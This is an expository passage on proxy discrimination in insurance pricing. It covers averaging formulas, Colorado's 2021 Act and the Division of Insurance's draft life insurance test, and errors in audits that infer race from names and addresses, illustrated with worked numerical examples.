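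Protecting several traits at once makes this worse. With five racial groups, two sexes and two disability categories, there are 20 combinations, some with very few customers. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) instead keeps the insurer's pricing rule but changes the probabilities that go into it. It combines the adjustments for the different traits using a barycentre, a kind of average of probability distributions.

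### Who pays for the correction

Averaging moves money between customers. In the two-group example, each member of A pays B a subsidy of 48 under the blind price and 72 under the scaled formula. An actuary who favours prices that match risk will consider the scaled formula worse.

Most of the lost accuracy, however, comes from banning the trait rather than from averaging it out. Lindholm and colleagues simulated health claims in which costs rise with age, women aged 20 to 40 cost more, and men of any age cost less. With sex in the model, the average squared error was 100, all of it due to unavoidable chance. The error rose to 197 with the blind price, which ignores sex, and to 218 with the averaged price, which also removes the proxy effect. In this simulation, a legislature that bans the use of sex has already accepted a loss of accuracy almost five times as large as the further loss from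 removing the proxy effect.

Competition is a more serious difficulty, whatever the size of the subsidy. Suppose one insurer charges 160 and 320, while a rival charges the blind prices of 120 and 360. Everyone with X = 0 goes to the rival, which breaks even on them. Everyone with X = 1 stays with the first insurer, which charges them 320 but pays out 360 on average, so it loses an average of 40 on each. It can survive only by raising that price to 360, the blind price. Because the blind price is the average cost of people with the same permitted characteristics, competition pulls prices towards it wherever the law bans only the open use of the trait.

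An insurer is therefore unlikely to adopt the formula on its own while competitors do not, and a regulator would have to require it of all insurers. Even then, healthy people may drop out where cover is voluntary. Lindholm and colleagues say they did not study this problem, known as adverse selection. They argue that an insurer can still use the full model, including the trait, to forecast its total claims and hold enough capital, because discrimination can arise only when the insurer divides that total among its customers.

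### From a fair cost to the price people pay

The formula corrects the predicted cost, but customers pay a market price that also includes expenses, commission and profit. Lindholm and colleagues describe price optimisation, in which an insurer randomly varies some customers' renewal prices, observes who leaves, and uses the results to set the most profitable price for each kind of customer.

Suppose an insurer uses the scaled formula, so everyone with X = 1 has a cost price of 320. It then adds 5% for customers who are likely to compare prices and 25% for those who are not, giving prices of 336 and 400. If 70% of A and 40% of B compare prices, members of A with X = 1 pay 355 on average and members of B with X = 1 pay 374. The gap comes entirely from the margin, since the cost price is the same for both groups. Averaging the trait out of the model that predicts who compares prices wouldn't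 remove the gap if the groups differ in how they shop.

The insurer could defend the risk part of its price and still charge one group a higher margin for the same risk. In life insurance, this would also be unfair discrimination in the traditional American sense. A fair cost model has even less influence over whom an insurer approaches and which policies it offers, and Metropolitan discriminated in both of these ways after states banned race-based premiums. A regulator therefore has to examine final prices and sales as well as the cost model.

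### Measuring the proxy effect in a finished price

Two recent papers provide tools for that examination. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, measure how far a set of prices is from the nearest set that avoids proxy discrimination. They count a price as free of it if it has the form

c + Σ_d v_d · m(x,d),

where c is a flat amount and the weights v_d are the same for every customer, are not negative and add up to at most 1. The measure is the share of the variation in prices that no such formula can reproduce, so it runs from 0 to 1. An auditor can calculate it without knowing how the insurer set its prices, but needs a cost model that includes the trait. It would also register a margin like the one above, since that margin varies for reasons unrelated to claims.

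Lindholm and colleagues tested the measure on car insurance, and there is no comparable test on health or life policies. The data covered 165,511 policy-years from an insurer that recorded ethnicity to monitor which customers it was reaching but did not use it for pricing. The second measure in the table is the share of price variation that comes from differences between the ethnic groups' average prices.

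| Price | Proxy discrimination | Differences between ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Trait used openly | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| Blind | 0.3% | 6.4% |
| Averaged | 0 | 5.3% |

The proxy effect in the blind price looked negligible overall, but it was concentrated among young drivers in one ethnic group, whose members also claimed much more often than others. Several rating variables contributed to it. The most prominent, which the researchers did not name for commercial reasons, was distributed differently in that group than in the others. An auditor who looked only at the overall figure could easily have dismissed the problem.

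The measure is also more lenient than the averaging formula. In the two-group example, the blind price scores only 2.8%, because the nearest price that scores zero charges 140 when X = 0 and 340 when X = 1. That price puts all the weight on B and subtracts a flat 60 from everyone. It charges people with X = 1 about 2.4 times as much as people with X = 0, although X only doubles the cost in either group. For ordinary blind prices, Lindholm and colleagues mention a stricter version that allows no flat amount and requires the weights to add up to 1. Under that version, the blind price scores 10%.

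*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) examines how the blind price changes when one variable, such as a customer's age, rises slightly, and splits the change into two parts. The direct part is the change in expected cost for men and women of that age. The proxy part is the change in the probability that the customer is a woman, multiplied by the difference in cost between women and men.

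In their car insurance data, the probability that a policyholder was a woman fell slightly with age, by at most about a quarter of a percentage point a year. If women's and men's expected claims differed by €100, each extra year of age would change the price by no more than €0.26 through its link with sex. They found weak but systematic proxy effects for sex in this data set and in a second one. The method can show that a variable is harmless or that it is a problem. However, it relies on the insurer's own models to estimate each effect, so if the insurer has misjudged how much men and women cost, the auditor's result will be wrong in the same way.

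## Colorado's test for unfair discrimination in life insurance

Insurers have little commercial reason to measure how much their prices depend on a protected trait, so a regulator usually has to make them do it. In 2021 Colorado passed a law requiring insurers to test for unfair discrimination if they use external consumer data. The Colorado Division of Insurance drafted a statistical test for life insurers in 2023, with fixed thresholds for approvals and premiums. The Division has not adopted the test, and in June 2026 it was still excusing insurers from reporting any results.

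### What the 2021 law counts as unfair discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) prohibits unfair discrimination based on race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. It covers marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims handling and reviews of whether a treatment is necessary, so it applies to health insurers as well as life insurers.

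Under the Act's definition, an insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses external consumer data, or a model that relies on them, and three conditions are met. The data or model must have "a correlation to" a protected trait, its use must lead to "a disproportionately negative outcome" for the group with that trait, and that outcome must exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs for underwriting". The insurer's intentions don't matter. The definition uses the word "includes", so unfair discrimination may cover other conduct too.

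The traditional American rule compares two people with the same risk, whereas this definition compares groups. Under the traditional rule, the life insurer in the earlier example may put people with poor credit in a worse class if poor credit predicts earlier death. In Colorado, the insurer would have to rely on the last part of the definition, since credit history correlates with race and a worse class is a negative outcome. The new ban applies in addition to Colorado's older one.

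The last part is hard to apply, because it compares the size of an outcome with a correlation. In the example of groups A and B, with blind prices of 120 and 360, members of B pay 144 more than members of A on average but cost 240 more. If the law only stops a group's extra premiums from exceeding its extra claims, the blind price passes. If each variable may raise the price only as much as it raises claims by itself, the blind price fails, because X doubles claims within each group but triples the price. The reference to "losses" favours the first, more lenient reading, under which the law would not prohibit the proxy discrimination in this example.

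The Act also lets life insurers keep using traditional underwriting information that bears directly on mortality, including medical information, family history, occupation and behaviour. Insurers need not test this information unless it is in a model that also uses external data. MassMutual's 2019 score, built on laboratory tests and a health questionnaire, would probably be exempt. Its later programme without blood tests uses credit information, so the Act would cover it. The Act does not require insurers to ask customers their race.

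The legislature left the details to the insurance commissioner, whose rules must give insurers a reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model and let them use data and models that the Division has already assessed and cleared. Reusing cleared data and models would save repeated testing, but a credit score that is harmless at one insurer may act as a proxy for race at another. How much the score reveals about race depends on the other variables in the model and on who the customers are.

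### Governance rules without a test

The Colorado Division of Insurance first regulated how insurers manage their models. Its *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to car and health insurers since October 2025.

An insurer that uses external data must keep an inventory of every external source and model, record their versions and purposes, and monitor the models for performance drift. The board or one of its committees must oversee this work. An insurer that buys a score such as TrueRisk Life remains responsible for it, although the vendor may send documents directly to the Division. When an insurer makes an adverse decision based on external data, it must give the person affected the information they need to respond.

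Each year, an officer signs a report of at most ten pages confirming that the insurer complies. Life insurers file theirs by 1 December, and car and health insurers by 1 July. An insurer that can't confirm compliance must submit a plan to correct the problem. An insurer that doesn't use external data files a statement saying so.

Health insurers have an extra duty. If external data or a model using them informs a decision to refuse or reduce requested care, a doctor or other provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for the decision. But the regulation does not count a patient's medical records as external data for health insurers. An algorithm like the one that used patients' past claims to predict cost might therefore fall outside the regulation if the Division treated those claims as medical records. Health insurers in the community-rated market already can't price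 on external data, so the regulation matters mainly for their decisions about care and marketing.

Two limits weaken the regulation. It requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination only by race, although the Act covers many more traits. It also requires them to correct discrimination they detect through testing "established by the Division", but the Division has not yet established any tests.

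### The 2023 draft, step by step

The Division published its draft test for life insurance underwriting in late September 2023. According to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023), the Division took comments until 26 October.

Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, an insurer would start by estimating the race of everyone who had applied since it began using external data. It would use Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, which infers race from names and addresses, to sort people into Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and White. Errors in inferred race can distort a measured gap between groups and its standard error.

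The insurer would then fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to its approval decisions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁·Hispanic + b₂·Black + b₃·API + controls.

Here p is the probability of approval, and each coefficient b compares one group with White applicants. The five factors the insurer may control for are policy type, face amount (the sum insured), age, gender and tobacco use. If no group's coefficient has a p-value below 0.05, testing stops. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if race made no difference to approval. If a coefficient is significant, the insurer converts it into percentage points and continues testing only if the gap is at least five points.

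For premiums, the insurer would fit a linear regression to the premium per $1,000 of face amount, with the same five controls. If a group's premiums differ significantly from those of White customers, the insurer would check whether the group's premiums are at least 5% above the average for all policies. If they are not, testing would stop.

An insurer that reaches either threshold must look for the cause by fitting the regression twice more with all its underwriting variables, both external and traditional, once without race and once with it. It then compares each external variable's coefficient in the two versions. If the coefficient changes, the Division would treat that variable, and any model that uses it, as unfairly discriminatory. The insurer would have to take reasonable steps at once to correct the problem, then test again to show that the correction worked. Insurers would repeat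 all of this testing each year.

### A gap of four points and a gap of six

Suppose an insurer has 16,000 White and 2,000 Black applicants who are alike in all five controls. It approves 90% of the White applicants and 86% of the Black applicants. The four-point gap is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is below five points, so the test ends there. If the insurer approves 84% of Black applicants instead, the gap is six points and it must examine its variables.

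In the four-point case, the insurer refuses 14% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants, so Black applicants are 40% more likely to be refused. An insurer that approved 99% of White applicants and 95% of Black applicants would also stop testing with a four-point gap, although it refused Black applicants five times as often. A threshold in percentage points therefore allows the largest relative disparities at insurers that refuse few people.

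Small insurers could pass with larger gaps. With 800 White and 100 Black applicants, the six-point gap has a p-value of about 0.07, so testing would stop before the five-point threshold applied. The gap would have to be about seven points to be significant. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) raised this problem in its comments to the Division. The five-point threshold keeps insurers from failing over tiny gaps that are significant only because the sample is very large, but the draft has no remedy for small insurers, which may have too few applicants of each race for a reliable result.

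Holistic AI, a company that sells AI audits, objected to using White applicants as the reference group and suggested comparing each group with the one that has the highest approval rate. If the insurer in the four-point case approved 94% of Asian applicants, Black applicants would be eight points behind the best-treated group, and the draft would still not require further testing. Holistic AI also recommended independent testing, which would bring work to companies like itself. The recommendation is still reasonable, because under the draft each insurer would run the regressions on its own models.

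The last stage might produce results like these for the insurer with the six-point gap. The coefficients, which are invented, show how strongly each variable affects the odds of approval.

| Variable | Type | Without race | With race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-based score | External | 0.80 | 0.65 | Must be corrected |
| Home ownership | External | 0.200 | 0.199 | Must be corrected |
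| Prescription history | Traditional | 1.10 | 0.85 | No action |

Home ownership fails because of a change of half a percent. Prescription history, whose coefficient changes most, stays as it is.

### Health and the first stage

The five controls do not include the applicant's health, which is the main thing a life insurer assesses. Suppose an insurer approves 95% of applicants without a serious illness and 45% of those with one, and treats applicants with the same health alike. If 10% of White applicants and 22% of Black applicants have such an illness, the insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 84% of Black applicants. The six-point gap comes entirely from health, not from external data. The Academy asked the Division to explain how it had chosen the controls, since health history seemed an appropriate one.

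There is a case for leaving health out of the first stage, which is a conditional demographic parity test with a short list of legitimate factors. Failing it only leads to more testing, and the last stage includes health with all the other variables. If the insurer could control for every medical variable at the start, it might attribute to health a gap that external data had helped to produce, since credit scores and illness are correlated. A crude first test is therefore acceptable if the later test separates the effects of health from those of external data well, but the draft's later test does not.

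The Act's test also depends on whether a negative outcome is out of proportion to losses, but the draft never has insurers compare approvals or premiums with each group's mortality. If a group pays 20% more, the first stage gives the same result whether its mortality is 20% higher or the same. The draft uses thresholds of five points and 5% in place of the Act's "reasonable correlation", but the Division did not derive them from mortality.

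### Five per cent above which average?

The premium threshold has a different flaw. The regression compares each group with White customers, but the 5% threshold is measured against the average for all policies, which includes the group in question. A larger group's high premiums raise that average more, so the group has to pay more relative to White customers to reach the threshold. For example, if all customers are either Black or White and Black customers hold a tenth of the policies, they reach the threshold when they pay 5.6% more than White customers. With half the policies, they reach it at 10.5% more.

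The draft also leaves unclear whether the insurer should adjust for age before making this comparison. If the insurer uses plain averages, it can overcharge a younger group at every age and still pass. Suppose half of White customers are 35 and pay $1 per $1,000 of coverage, and the other half are 55 and pay $5. Black customers pay 10% more at each age, but 80% of them are 35. White customers then pay $3.00 on average and Black customers $1.98. The regression would detect the gap at each age, but testing would still stop because $1.98 is below the overall average.

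Premiums also differ between products. The Academy pointed out that the draft groups whole life insurance, which has guaranteed terms, with universal life insurance, which does not. The draft also groups fully underwritten policies with simplified ones, which have higher expected mortality. If one racial group buys more of the simplified policies, the regression would show a gap in premiums even if everyone who bought the same policy paid the same price.

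The Academy proposed comparing people who applied for the same type of policy. That would give a cleaner estimate, but it would miss the kind of steering Metropolitan did after the state bans, when it pushed non-white customers towards more expensive policies. The draft's broad categories could pick up some of this. To measure prices precisely and also detect steering, a regulator needs a separate test of who ends up with which policy. The draft also covers only applicants, so it can't show whom an insurer chose not to approach, although the Act applies to marketing.

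### Why a change in a coefficient proves little

The Division compares coefficients because, if credit history predicts a decision partly by revealing race, adding race to the regression should account for that part and shrink the coefficient for credit. But the Academy pointed out that adding a variable to a regression often changes the other coefficients, because the software estimates them all together. With real data, hardly any coefficient would stay exactly the same, and the draft sets no minimum size for a change, so almost any external variable that reached this stage would fail.

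A variable can fail the test even when it reveals nothing about race. Suppose a credit score is either good or bad, and equally common in two racial groups of the same size. Underwriters approve 90% of group A with good scores and 75% with bad ones. They judge group B more harshly, approving 75% and 50%. A good score triples the odds of approval within each group, from 3 to 1 up to 9 to 1 in A, and from even to 3 to 1 in B. A regression that leaves out race combines the groups, so the approval rates are 82.5% and 62.5%, and the odds differ by a factor of only 2.83. The coefficient therefore changes once the insurer adds race, and the credit score fails the test. The insurer would have to correct the score, but not the underwriters' harsher treatment of group B.

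The test can also make the opposite and more serious error of missing proxy discrimination completely. With the blind prices in the example, everyone with X = 0 pays 120 and everyone with X = 1 pays 360, whatever their group. Regressing these premiums on X gives a coefficient of 240, and adding race to the regression does not change it, because the insurer charged people with the same X the same price. The test therefore detects no discrimination, even though X exaggerates the difference in risk.

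This is because the draft looks at the insurer's decisions, which follow from the permitted variables by design. Race influenced how the insurer set the weights, and an auditor has to look at claims to see that influence. If the insurer ran the same pair of linear regressions on claims, adding race would lower the coefficient for X from 240 to 150. The difference of 90 is the part of X's effect that came from revealing race.

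A logistic regression on approval decisions also has no finite best coefficients if a weighted sum of the variables and a single cut-off determine every decision, because ever larger coefficients keep fitting the data better. In practice, human judgment and complicated rules make the decisions irregular enough for the software to produce an answer. But the coefficients may then change because the regression represents the rules badly, and this problem would be worst with a complex model built from decision trees.

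A test based on deaths instead of decisions would be slow for a single insurer. MassMutual needed about 15 years of applications to collect 15,700 deaths, and a small company might see only a few in Colorado each year. The firms that sell scores have data on millions of people, so they are better placed to run this test, if they can obtain or estimate race. The draft instead makes each insurer responsible for testing.

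### Which variables an insurer may keep

Insurers have to correct only external variables. The draft counts credit history, purchases, home ownership, education, court records and readings from wearable devices as external, along with any score built from such data. Traditional factors include answers on the application, family history, prescription records, driving records, adult felony convictions, and the applicant's declared income and assets.

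This follows the exemptions in the Act, and it makes sense for medical factors. A diagnosis of heart disease describes the applicant's own body, whereas home ownership is only indirectly related to mortality. But the list also protects felony convictions and income, which are not medical and correlate with race in the United States. An insurer whose credit score failed the test could give more weight to declared income, and the racial gap might hardly change.

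The Academy wanted the Division to add medical claims data to the traditional list, and possibly electronic health records. Underwriters use both, but adding these data to the list would exempt them from correction. If Black applicants had received less care than equally ill White applicants, a model that learned from those records could misjudge their mortality, and the draft would give the insurer no reason to fix it.

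### The life insurers' alternative

The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade association, had resisted detailed rules from the start. Its senior actuary, Brian Bayerle, called Colorado's approach "extremely prescriptive" and saw little benefit to consumers in the data it would collect (InsuranceNewsNet, *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*). On 17 June 2024 the ACLI presented its own version of a testing rule (Willkie, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025).

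The following month, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) commented on the ACLI's proposal in a letter to the commissioner. Insurers could choose how to infer race, and could use several methods to see whether the results changed. They would first run a screening test using the model's outcome and a set of control variables, then find out which variables contribute to a disparity, and then correct it. Besides removing variables, an insurer might, for instance, retrain a model with a constraint or average out the protected trait, though the Academy wanted the ACLI to say which corrections it had in mind.

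The Academy welcomed this flexibility but asked for clarity on whether the "model outcome" in the screening formula already accounted for the control variables. This matters for a score like MassMutual's, which ranks people within their own sex, smoking status and age band, because controlling for age again would do little. The Academy also doubted that insurers needed to begin with a regression, and suggested that they check the training data for problems before building a model. It warned that Colorado might have too few life insurance applications for statistically significant results once an insurer separated them by product and underwriting method.

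After the Division met to discuss the proposal on 3 September 2024, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) sent another letter. The Academy agreed with participants who had said that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test, because many factors outside the model affect them. It also suggested that the ACLI update its draft in response to the comments. The objection to testing premiums holds when the test is meant to check a model, but an insurer with a fair model can still charge one group a higher margin, which a test of risk classes alone would miss.

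Consumer groups had supported the law itself. Consumer Federation of America's *Colorado Bill to Address Discriminatory Insurance Pricing Heads to Governor Polis's Desk* (2021) praised a bill that would make insurers show that their practices did not discriminate unfairly, and change them if algorithms or external data led to unfair discrimination. The group's public response to the ACLI's proposal, if it made one, is harder to find. For consumers, the weak point is the choice of method. Suppose an insurer estimates race in two ways, and finds a gap of six points with one and four with the other. If it can choose which result to report, it will probably report four. Requiring insurers to publish every result, or to choose a method before seeing any, would prevent this while keeping most of the flexibility. New York's guidance also gives insurers considerable freedom over how to test.

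The ACLI's approach is better for finding out why a gap exists, because an insurer can choose a test that fits its model. The Division's draft is easier to enforce, and its fixed thresholds let a regulator compare companies. A workable rule could combine a standard screen for every insurer with a second stage based on mortality, and set how large a proxy effect must be before an insurer has to correct it.

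### The waiver and what remains in force

Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to describe their testing in their annual reports, but there is no official test. The Colorado Division of Insurance therefore waived that part of the report in October 2024. A year later, its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) limited the waiver to life insurers' reports for 2024 and 2025, and stated that the Division would expect later reports to cover testing.

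The Division dropped that deadline when it amended the bulletin on 10 June 2026. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the waiver now lasts until the Division adopts testing rules and covers life, car and health insurers. Life insurers could therefore leave testing out of the reports due on 1 December 2026. The Division does not appear to have adopted or proposed a new test since June.

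The Act's general ban on unfair discrimination still applies, and the commissioner can investigate any insurer's use of external data or models. But without a test, the Division and an insurer would have to argue over how large a gap is too large, which traits to check and what "reasonable correlation" means. An insurer may run its own tests, but it has no official result to aim for and could find evidence of discrimination that it would then have to correct.

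The Act makes the documents that insurers give the Division confidential and bars their use as evidence in private lawsuits. Without the insurer's consent, the commissioner may publish only combined or anonymised data. The legislature also required the Division to report each year on any changes in insurance rates caused by the ban, but that requirement expired on 1 July 2025, before the Division had adopted a test that could have changed rates.

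In May 2026 Colorado passed a broader law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which takes effect in January 2027. A company that uses automated decision technology to make an important decision against someone must explain the technology's role within 30 days and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The law treats insurers subject to the 2021 Act as already complying in their insurance business, so an applicant refused life insurance because of a credit-based score generally can't rely on these rights. It also adds a provision to the 2021 Act, which may give insurers further duties. For now, the applicant mainly depends on the complaints process that Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to have.

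## How reliable statistical audits of insurance prices are

Colorado's draft test for life insurers uses estimates of each applicant's race and regressions on the insurer's own decisions. Two studies published in 2026 examined similar methods and found errors large enough to change an audit's conclusion. Both used car insurance prices, and there are no comparable studies of life or health insurance. The same causes of error apply in those markets, but the errors may differ in size.

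### Inferring race from a name and an address

Most insurers don't record race, so an auditor has to estimate it. The standard method combines a person's surname and address with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) ÷ Σ_r′ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′).

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, taken from census tables. P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in area g. The sum runs over all groups and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The version in Colorado's draft also multiplies by the share of each group with the person's first name.

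Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. One zip code is home to 0.4% of the country's Black people and 0.1% of its White people. The estimated chance that someone there with that surname is Black is 0.4 × 0.004 ÷ (0.4 × 0.004 + 0.6 × 0.001), or 73%. If their first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, the estimate rises to 84%. If the same person lived in a zip code with 0.05% of the country's Black people and 0.1% of its White people, the estimate from surname and address alone would be 25%. The estimate for the same person therefore depends heavily on where they live.

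The formula assumes that, within a racial group, names are unrelated to addresses. Relatives who share a surname often live near one another, so this is only roughly true. The census tables also omit surnames shared by fewer than 100 people (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai 2026, *ℓBISG*), so the estimate for people with those surnames uses only their address.

Chasalow and colleagues' method replaces the tables with lists of names typical of each group, and a language model can write these lists. The method could be useful in Colorado, where the 2021 Act also covers religion and ethnic origin, because the tables don't help with either. It gave accurate results for Chinese and Japanese people in the 1900 US census and for religious sects in Lebanon. A list alone would mislead an auditor, so the method also has to use data on where each group lives. For example, "Lee" is on the list of Asian surnames,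 but most Florida voters called Lee are White or Black.

### How a six-point gap shrinks to 4.5

An auditor usually labels each person with their most probable group and then compares the groups. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of group A and 84% of group B, a gap of 6 points. Suppose also that 80% of the people labelled B truly belong to B, as do 5% of those labelled A. The approval rate for people labelled B is then 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 90% = 85.2%, and for people labelled A it is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 84% = 89.7%. The auditor measures a gap of 4.5 points, which is below the five-point threshold in Colorado's draft, so testing would stop.

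Chasalow and colleagues prove that, in general, the measured gap between two groups equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which in this example is 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75. This holds even if every estimated probability is exactly right, because the auditor loses information by treating a 73% chance as a certainty. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 4.5 more precise.

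Adding up each person's race probabilities gives a more accurate estimate of a group's share than labelling each person with their most probable race. When Chasalow and colleagues labelled every Florida voter this way, they overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points. Adding up the probabilities cut the error to 1.4 points. Measuring a gap between groups is harder because the result also depends on whether the people the method gets wrong are typical of their group.

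Audits of insurance prices may be unreliable when they infer race from names and addresses, partly because this method often misclassifies married women. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) tested the standard method on voter files from the six US states that record self-reported race. Using first names, surnames and addresses, it correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. For Hispanic people the figures were 85.8% and 79.0%. Many of the errors were for women who had taken the surname of a husband of another race. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who had the same surname, the method correctly classified 10.9%. Using their earlier surnames raised this to 50.6%.

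Women whose married surnames led to the wrong inferred race also differed politically from other women of their race, so the errors did not average out. A statistical correction designed for inferred race nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party support among Asian voters. Nobody has shown that these women also differ in mortality, but income and health could easily vary with whom people marry. Colorado's draft controls for gender, but this does not correct a woman's race label. Insurers that record former surnames could use them to infer race.

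### Errors in both directions in North Carolina

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) measured how errors in proxy race affect an audit of prices in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters with driving licences, whose voter registrations include self-reported race, and assigned each the average car insurance premium for their zip code, age and sex. The premiums came from a comparison website and were for a standard driver with good credit and a clean record.

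The method labelled 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as White. The study's 74% accuracy figure for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who had reported being Black. An auditor who mistakes it for the share of Black people the method labels correctly will be too confident in the method.

The table shows how many more dollars a month each group paid than White voters. For the second column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their self-reported race and then compared the groups by inferred race, which isolates the effect of misclassifying voters' race. The last two columns adjust for age, sex, and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment.

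| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race | Self-reported, adjusted | Inferred, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

Mixing the groups by mislabelling voters' race would, by itself, have hidden about a third of the premium gap between Black and White voters. The group labelled Black included many White voters, which cut its extra premium from $2.66 to $2.08. The group labelled White included many Black voters, which raised its average premium by $0.37 and left a gap of $1.71. But an auditor would have measured a gap of $3.42, which is 29% too large. The measured gap was 6% too small for Hispanic voters and 14% too small for Asian voters.

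Labelling errors can widen the measured gap when they depend on neighbourhood. Suppose premiums are $40 a month in one zip code, where 80 of 100 drivers are Black, and $30 in another, where 20 of 100 are. Black drivers pay $38 on average and White drivers $32, a gap of $6. If the method labels everyone as a member of the local majority, the auditor compares $40 with $30 and measures a gap of $10. The formula for mixing would have predicted only $3.60. It fails here because the White drivers labelled Black pay the same as their Black neighbours, which is more than most White drivers pay.

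The North Carolina data fit this explanation. For every 100 Black voters a zip code had beyond what the statewide proportion would predict, the method's overcount of Black voters grew by about 22. Some of the remaining errors were still related to premiums after adjustment for the zip code's racial mix, income, poverty and unemployment.

Car premiums in this study could differ by race only through zip code, age and sex, because everything else about the driver was fixed. That probably makes the neighbourhood effect look larger than it would be in life insurance, where prices depend mainly on health, age and sex. The effect won't disappear in life insurance, though, because credit-based scores also vary between neighbourhoods. A life insurer that used little neighbourhood-related data would be more likely to understate its gap, as in the 4.5-point example.

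Audits that use health data can also be wrong when patients' race is recorded late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found that gaps between racial groups measured before the records were complete could be too large or too small, depending on the illness and the groups compared. Inferring the missing race from names and addresses did not reliably correct this, and often overstated how common an illness was in minority groups.

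### When prices contain no chance

Even an auditor who knew everyone's race would have to decide whether a price gap between racial groups could be due to chance. Auditors usually judge this using the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate would move if they drew another sample. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) argues that the ordinary formula for the standard error does not suit prices set by an algorithm.

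Regression divides each outcome into a part that the variables explain and a remainder. In a study of deaths, the remainder is largely chance, since two people with the same characteristics can die decades apart. A pricing algorithm with no randomness always gives the same profile the same price, so the remainder in an audit of its prices consists of whatever the auditor's simple regression misses, such as a surcharge for certain areas. The ordinary formula for standard errors assumes that the remainder's typical size is the same everywhere, but surcharges may well be concentrated in minority areas.

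Suppose an auditor compares 900 mostly White zip codes with 100 mostly minority ones, and the residuals have a standard deviation of $20 in the White areas and $60 in the minority areas. The ordinary formula pools the residuals and gives a standard error of $2.83. Using each group's own standard deviation gives √(20²/900 + 60²/100), or $6.04. The ordinary formula therefore puts a $10 price gap at 3.5 standard errors, when it is really 1.7, which many auditors would not count as significant. If the larger residuals were in the White areas, the two standard errors would swap, and the ordinary formula would make the auditor too cautious.

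Auditors can correct the standard errors with an existing formula, the "sandwich" estimator, which uses each observation's own residual. It takes almost no computation and also works when the outcome is partly random, as when a life insurance underwriter overrides the model. It still treats the profiles as a random sample from a larger population, which makes sense for an insurer's applicants but less so for an auditor who has quotes from nearly every zip code in a state and already knows the gap for the profile it tested.

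A second problem affects tests for proxies that compare a variable's coefficient with and without race in the regression, as the last stage of Colorado's draft does. The draft calculates no standard error for the change. According to Huang and Hooker, auditors who do calculate one usually add the variances of the two coefficients as if they came from separate samples. But both regressions use the same prices, so the coefficients rise and fall together and most of the uncertainty cancels out in the subtraction, which means that adding the variances overstates the standard error.

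Suppose two coefficients each have a standard error of 0.020 and their correlation is 0.99. Treating them as independent gives their difference a standard error of 0.028. The correct formula subtracts twice the covariance from the sum of the variances, which gives a standard error of 0.0028. A difference of 0.02 between them is then about seven standard errors instead of 0.7.

### The Illinois quotes

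Huang and Hooker applied both corrections to quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. In each of 923 zip codes, the quotes are for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Average premiums were 35.5% higher in the 104 zip codes where at least half of the residents were not White than in the others, but the state's figure for insurers' losses per car was only 11.6% higher.

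After adjustment for those losses and for being in Chicago, every insurer charged more in minority zip codes, by between $34 and $158 a year. The ordinary formula, without the corrections, would also have found all 34 gaps. The corrections made individual insurers' standard errors anywhere from 31% lower to 78% higher.

In the proxy test, Huang and Hooker checked whether the coefficient on the suspected proxy, the state's measure of risk, changed when they added the minority indicator. None of the 34 insurers' coefficients changed significantly under the usual standard error formula, but all of them did under the correct formula, which cut the standard error by 92% on average. At Farmers Automobile, the coefficient changed by 22.2%, which was about 1 standard error under the usual formula and more than 12 under the correct one.

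When the standard errors are this small, almost any change is statistically significant, so the result depends on how large a change must be to matter. Huang and Hooker chose 10% as a matter of judgment, and 16 insurers exceeded it. Oddly, USAA Casualty was flagged for charging only $35 more in minority areas, a change of 11.5%, while Metropolitan Group was not flagged for charging $120 more, a change of 9.3%.

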